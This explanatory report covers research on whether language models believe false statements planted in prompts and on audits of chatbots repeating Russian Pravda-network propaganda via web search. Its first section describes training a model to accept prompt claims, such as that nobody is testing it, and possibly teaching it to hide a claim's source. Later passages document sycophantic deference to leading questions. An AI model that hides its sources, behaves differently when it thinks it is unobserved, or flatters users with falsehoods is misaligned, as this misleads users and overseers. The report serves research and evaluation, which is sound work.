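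### When the prompt simply states a falsehood

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any statement placed between special markers in its prompt. To distinguish belief from going along with the text, they counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the statement and didn't mention the prompt as its source in either its answer or its reasoning.

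Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, often went along with a false statement in its prompt but usually cited the prompt as the source. In one test, it acted on the statement in 30 per cent of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. So most of its apparent belief was closer to answering questions about a supplied text. An experiment that recorded only the answers would have missed this.

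The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim, so the model learned to write as if such statements were true. On simple questions about claims it had not been trained on, the belief rate rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on a hundred claims, and to 86 per cent after ten thousand. This model therefore needed considerable training before it treated a statement in its prompt as its own knowledge.

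In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure of a claim, then said that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. The trained model kept to the claim more often than the original model did, but less often than a model fine-tuned only on documents about that claim. Slocum and colleagues had similarly found that, under pressure, models gave up claims from a prompt more easily than claims from training.

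Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt made the model stick to the claim more firmly, but it may have taught the model to hide the claim's source rather than believe the claim more. The researchers therefore looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false statement, but not when the trained model did. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had both models read answers written by the trained model.

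Claims about events after the model's training data ended were an exception. These were among the easiest claims to implant through training in Slocum's experiments, but in Sutradhar and Roger's, the model tended to attribute them to the prompt because the prompt was its only source of information about them. If that is typical, a model given the Varnholm article might write that the article blames the council, instead of stating as fact that the council is to blame. But Sutradhar and Roger used models with 7 to 27 billion weights and tested mainly single sentences, which contained no argument to evaluate. They expect more capable models to detect conflicts with what they learned in training more easily.

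### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models seem more resistant on average, but not to every kind of argument. Among the Llama models that Shen and colleagues tested, larger ones were more resistant overall, but the middle size was worse than the smallest at resisting equivocation. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes attempts to persuade six smaller or older models over several turns. On medical questions in one version of the test, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights scored 10.3 for robustness against its most effective kind of source appeal, while the model with 7 billion scored 26.2 (higher is better).

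Reasoning before answering also helps in some cases. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance to most fallacies rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by about two. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reviews a simulation in which reasoning models followed the majority 3 per cent of the time, compared with up to 19 per cent for other models. It also describes evidence that false premises reduced accuracy on facts a model could otherwise state correctly by 10 to 72 per cent, and that training models to reason didn't remove the problem. That work traced the weakness to training models to follow instructions. If this is right, more reasoning won't help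 much when a model goes along with a text because it has inferred that the user wants it to.

A debate tests a model's judgement differently, because it presents a case for each side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges answered correctly 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent after it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. People had more room to improve, because the researchers had chosen about half of them for holding the wrong general belief.

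Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the question in groups. In groups of similar models, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed. Because the wrong side in these debates had a strong advocate, the results are better evidence about well-argued falsehoods than about crude propaganda.

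Most of these models are at least a year old, though the newer ones that Robinson tested still followed fluent but malicious advice. A newer model may well be better at resisting a badly written article, but resistance to bad arguments is useful only if the model can still accept good ones.

### Accepting good corrections

A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on Shen's test, but it would also keep a wrong answer after a user pointed out a real mistake. To measure discernment, researchers need to know how often a model gives up right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures both, and describes a method that trains a model on examples of resisting misleading arguments and accepting sound ones.

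Kim and Khashabi subtract the first rate from the second. The difference was 25 points for side-by-side comparison, the best result, and 17 points for "The answer should be", which was among the worst. Side-by-side comparison therefore made models less deferential and better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

Whether a model should listen to arguments against its answers depends on what share of them are bad. Suppose that 50 of 100 challenges are wrong and that the model's own answer is right in exactly those cases. At the average rates for side-by-side comparison, it gives up about 16 right answers and corrects about 28 wrong ones, for a net gain of 12 right answers. If 90 challenges are wrong, it gives up about 28 right answers and corrects only about 6 wrong ones, so it would do better to ignore every challenge. Gains and losses are equal when about 64 per cent of challenges are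 wrong. A propagandist who fills a model's prompt with bad arguments could therefore make it less accurate even if it is better than chance at telling bad arguments from good ones.

Developers could make their models harder to persuade, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight different information deserves makes models less responsive to their prompts in general. Robinson's safeguard against malicious advice had a similar drawback.

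*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that would help separate these possibilities. Researchers would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible false one, insufficient evidence, or an explicit instruction to answer as if a document were true. They would decide in advance which source should prevail, then count both justified and mistaken changes of answer. They would also vary the source's authority separately from the persuasiveness of the text.

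None of the experiments above used text as badly written as a typical Pravda article, so this last comparison matters most for crude propaganda. In Varnholm's case, researchers could give a model well-written and badly written versions of the same case against the council, then repeat the test with the evidence removed from both. A discerning model would take the volunteer's clumsy account seriously if it included the laboratory report, and would give little weight to a polished article that only made accusations.

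## Do chatbots repeat propaganda that they find on the web?

A chatbot with web search can fetch a real Pravda article into its prompt and answer from it. Since early 2025, several groups have tested how such chatbots handle Russian claims, and the share of answers they counted as failures ranges from 4 to about 70 per cent. Their questions differed in wording, subject and language. Some groups also counted any link to a Russian state source as a failure, while others counted only answers that confirmed a falsehood.

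### What the Pravda network publishes

The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014, while the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites about 182 domains across 74 countries. The counts probably differ because the network keeps growing and because researchers don't all treat its subdomains as separate sites. ISD found that most of the articles came from Telegram channels, and the rest from state media and other sources.

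The American Sunlight Project inferred from the sites' poor design and tiny readership that they were meant for crawlers. But DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) suggests another purpose, which is to reach more people and get around sanctions. The European Union blocked the state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, and a copy of their articles on a new domain stays available until somebody blocks that domain too. This would explain the copying, the translations and the many domains, but not why the sites are so hard to read. DFRLab describes them as apparently fully automated, so perhaps nobody checked whether they were readable.

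### Audits with very different results

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers supported false claims (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). ISD counted citations instead and found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine.

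Demos, a British think tank, tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Nilsson-Julien (2026) explains in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded the organisation. Miller (2026), the audit's lead researcher, writes in *AI Manipulation* that it covered 3,000 answers.

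Three more audits followed in 2026. The American broadcaster NPR ran one with NewsGuard and described it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little mainstream coverage for its audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), came from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga and analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

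| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the network | 10 chatbots | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions about Russian claims | 4 chatbots | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, in five languages | 4 chatbots | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
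| Miller | 50 claims from the Foundation | 5 models | Endorsing the claims or treating them as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 15 false claims, each put neutrally and as a leading question | 6 chatbots | Failing to debunk a claim clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 2 models | Repeating a claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in three languages | 4 assistants | Citing a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 4.0% to 34.6% |

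### Questions that assume the answer

One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", referring to Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, but The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, reports that six of the ten chatbots confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues changed the question to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to answer yes or no. These changes make it easier for a model to reject the claim, and probably explain part of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent.

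NewsGuard's scoring may explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard included in its count some answers that identified a claim as disinformation, and that it hadn't published its full list of questions. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post hostile to this kind of audit, says NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss journalists that an answer counted if it only agreed with the falsehood in the question.

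Leading questions are still worth testing, since someone who has already read a false story may well ask about it that way. But a model that agrees with a leading question may be deferring to the user rather than relying on anything it found. The wording can also change what the model finds. The chatbots ISD tested cited Russian state sources more often when a question was biased in Russia's favour, perhaps because searching for biased terms returns pages that share the bias.

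Chatbots don't always accept a false premise. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six rejected the premise. Presumably other news organisations had covered the attack, so the chatbots could find more reliable reports.

The flyingpenguin post also argues that Demos asked leading questions and that its audit can't show whether models retrieved claims from the web or learned them in training. Miller reports that the answers cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, which suggests that the models often retrieved it. But a model that repeated a claim could have taken it from its training or from the question itself. Repeating the questions with search turned off, and again with the Foundation's pages removed from the search results, would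 help show where the claims came from.

Demos also inferred that the operation had designed its pages for machines, partly because 98 per cent of the pages it checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent because, according to flyingpenguin, a common plugin for the publishing software WordPress applies that setting by default, and Demos's own page announcing the report has it too.

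### Subjects that nobody else covers

Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots 13 questions. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Of the 416 answers, 34 linked to a Pravda site. Of those, 20 were about the obscure stories, 14 were about NewsGuard's questions, and none were about the widely debunked claims.

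The researchers concluded that data voids, not grooming, explained the links. If grooming had worked, they argued, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But the two explanations are compatible, because a flood of propaganda is most likely to reach a model where there is a data void. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's original report, also treats voids as gaps that propaganda exploits.

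Alyukov and colleagues argue more convincingly that the network doesn't seem to deliberately target subjects that lack other coverage, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them. Targeting may be unnecessary, however, since a network that publishes millions of articles will sometimes have the only page on a subject by chance.

GDI chose its questions from such subjects, including whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media said that it had. GDI found no mainstream coverage and says this is because the capture never happened. Invented events often go uncovered, since newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. The same could happen in Varnholm, where a newspaper would have no reason to write that the council hadn't poisoned the water until somebody accused it.

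Very implausible claims may also go unanswered, because journalists don't think them worth rebutting. When Demos asked GPT-4.1 Mini about the claim that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, the model cited an article by the Foundation as evidence. This is one of the clearest cases of a model repeating something that most people would presumably reject.

It is weaker evidence about capable models, though. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, and OpenAI pointed out that it had offered the model only to developers and had since retired it. Mistral, a French company whose model also repeated one of the Foundation's claims, said that its finished assistant has reasoning and context checks that the tested model lacked. Across all five models, 52 per cent of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

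Wack, who studied DC Weekly, has since found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR reports that he and others also found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. So publishing a good account of a neglected subject could improve their answers through both retrieval and training.

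### When an answer counts as repetition

GDI's figure of about 70 per cent includes answers that mentioned a claim and then cast doubt on it. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 said that the claim that Volnoye had been captured came from Russia's Ministry of Defence, that every report it had found was from Russian state media, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. A careful journalist would have written roughly the same thing from those sources.

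GDI also reported how the models presented the claims they repeated. Its figures look different when converted into shares of all 128 answers from each model.

| How the answer treated the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it with a source but no judgement | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

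By the last measure, the two models failed in 20 and 34 per cent of answers. Those rates are still high, but the questions were about subjects on which the models had little else to read. The difference between the models also suggests that how a model uses its sources matters. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark of 60 models that produced a similar ranking, with Claude models at the top and Mistral's in the bottom third. However, another Claude model scored the answers, so the scores may be biased towards Claude models.

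The Demos score of 16.6 per cent has a different problem, because it includes answers that treated the Foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted those as support. In their own study, about ten answers with Pravda links presented the matter as "conflicting reports", and including them would raise the failure rate from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. A further 30.9 per cent of Demos's answers discussed the subject without telling users that a source was under sanctions. That omission is important, but those answers didn't necessarily repeat a false claim.

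NPR scored answers more strictly, counting an answer as a debunk only if it began by denying the claim, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, though the story came from a video impersonating the magazine, and it did not say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google complained that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, which may be true, but someone who reads only the first paragraph would still be misinformed.

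Citations are an even less reliable measure. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot linked to a Pravda site in 28 of its 104 answers. Across all the chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. When Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) tested chatbots on the Baltic states, ChatGPT linked to an article by the Foundation without quoting it, and Claude listed two Pravda articles among its sources.

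Counting links can also miss sources that influenced an answer. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out what Claude had used. Reporters Without Borders used a broader measure and found that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That finding matters mainly for enforcing sanctions.

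### The language of the question

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the largest effect of language. Assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian about the Latvian election, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. In a similar test on the Swedish election, assistants cited such sources in 20.9 per cent of answers in Russian.

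ISD's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* had found much smaller differences between languages. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for German and French. But ISD didn't test Russian. A search in Russian naturally returns more pages from Russia, where the state controls much of the media. NPR asked its questions only in English, so its encouraging results may not apply to people who use chatbots in Russian.

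The Latvian results also count against both usual explanations. The Pravda network made up only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, far behind openly Russian state media and institutions, and citations didn't increase before the election. Hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the main reason assistants cite them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mostly blame the way assistants retrieve sources.

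The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. State media report many ordinary facts, such as the date of an election, and a model can use those without repeating the state's opinions. So a citation rate of 34.6 per cent doesn't mean a third of the answers given to Russian speakers contained propaganda.

### From the question to the answer

The question about Volnoye shows where a model could use its judgement and where a search engine has already made the choice.

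1. The model turns the question into search terms. "Volnoye captured" will probably find announcements of a capture, while "Volnoye control independent confirmation" might find reports that challenge them.
2. The search engine selects and ranks pages. It can return only pages in its index, and it may rank them partly by links from other sites. ISD found hundreds of webpages that cite the Pravda network, and a search engine may count such a link in the network's favour even when its author meant to criticise it.
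3. The service puts some of these pages, or extracts from them, into the prompt. The model can now compare their claims and ask who published them, but it can't weigh a page it never receives.
4. The model writes the answer. It can state the claim as fact, attribute it, or say that the evidence is insufficient.

The model can search again if the sources look poor. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources usually produces a better second answer. This agrees with the earlier findings that models can often judge a source but don't always do so unprompted.

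GDI asked Mistral Large the same question eight times and got four kinds of answer. Some stated as fact that Russia had captured Volnoye, some attributed the claim to the ministry without comment, and others added a warning. In the best answers, Mistral noted that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the front line, didn't list Volnoye among the villages Russia had recently captured, and concluded that there was no evidence for the claim. So Mistral could judge the claim correctly but didn't do so consistently.

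Noticing what a source leaves out can greatly change how likely a claim seems. Suppose the reader begins with even odds that Russia has captured the village. The ministry would announce a capture 95 per cent of the time if it had happened and 30 per cent of the time if it hadn't, so the announcement alone raises the probability to about 76 per cent. Suppose also that the Institute would not mention the village 20 per cent of the time after a real capture and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. Its silence then lowers the probability to about 41 per cent. A model that considered only the pages making the claim would still put it at 76 per cent.

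NPR's comparison with ordinary search gives some evidence that models add useful judgement. NPR counted a search page as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood. Search engines still failed more often than chatbots, although both linked to state media at similar rates. The chatbots must have either found better pages elsewhere or made better use of what they found. For example, when NPR asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

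The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. So having a language model read the results doesn't guarantee good judgement, and much seems to depend on the product. Even Claude was more likely to cite state-aligned sources in the answers where it failed than in those where it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have been unable to find better ones on those questions.

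Blocking known propaganda sites is a simple way to intervene before the model reads anything. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often with the list as without it (10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample was too small to rule out a real effect. Still, removing the false pages doesn't supply a true account, and other sites may have repeated the same claims.

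### Half a million answers a month

None of these audits shows how often ordinary people receive such answers. In a post on the subject, the American Sunlight Project estimated that people in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine every month. For each country, it multiplied together five numbers:

- the country's population
- the share of people who use chatbots for news
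- the share of searches that are about Ukraine
- the average number of prompts in a visit to a chatbot
- the share of answers about Ukraine that cite Russian state-attributed sources, which ISD had put at about 18 per cent.

The Project calls the result a conservative baseline, mainly because it assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots visits one only once a month. That does seem too low, but other assumptions could make the estimate too high. The population includes young children, and people may search for Ukraine on Google more often than they ask a chatbot about it. The share of searches is also uncertain, because Google Trends reports a term's popularity relative to other terms. In the Project's example, Trump's share is a third because the only other term is the World Cup. Adding more terms would reduce his share, so the result depends on which subjects the researchers compared.

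The last number is the most doubtful. ISD counted any citation of a Russian state-attributed source, whatever the answer said about the source. Some of its questions were biased in favour of Russia, and these made such citations more likely. Yet the Project presents its result as an estimate of exposure to "groomed outputs", which suggests that a campaign had changed the answers.

The estimate implies about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. If 5 per cent of them supported a false claim, as in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, that would be about 140,000 answers. This is probably an overestimate, because every question in the audit was about disinformation and most people's questions aren't. If the Pravda network accounted for 1 per cent of the citations in the Project's estimate, as it did in the Latvian study, only about 5,000 answers a month would cite it.

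These figures depend on the Project's first four numbers, which are uncertain, so they aren't better estimates of exposure. But they show that the result could change by a factor of a hundred depending on what "Russian-influenced" means. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Researchers could then count the questions people ask about Ukraine and test chatbots on a representative sample.
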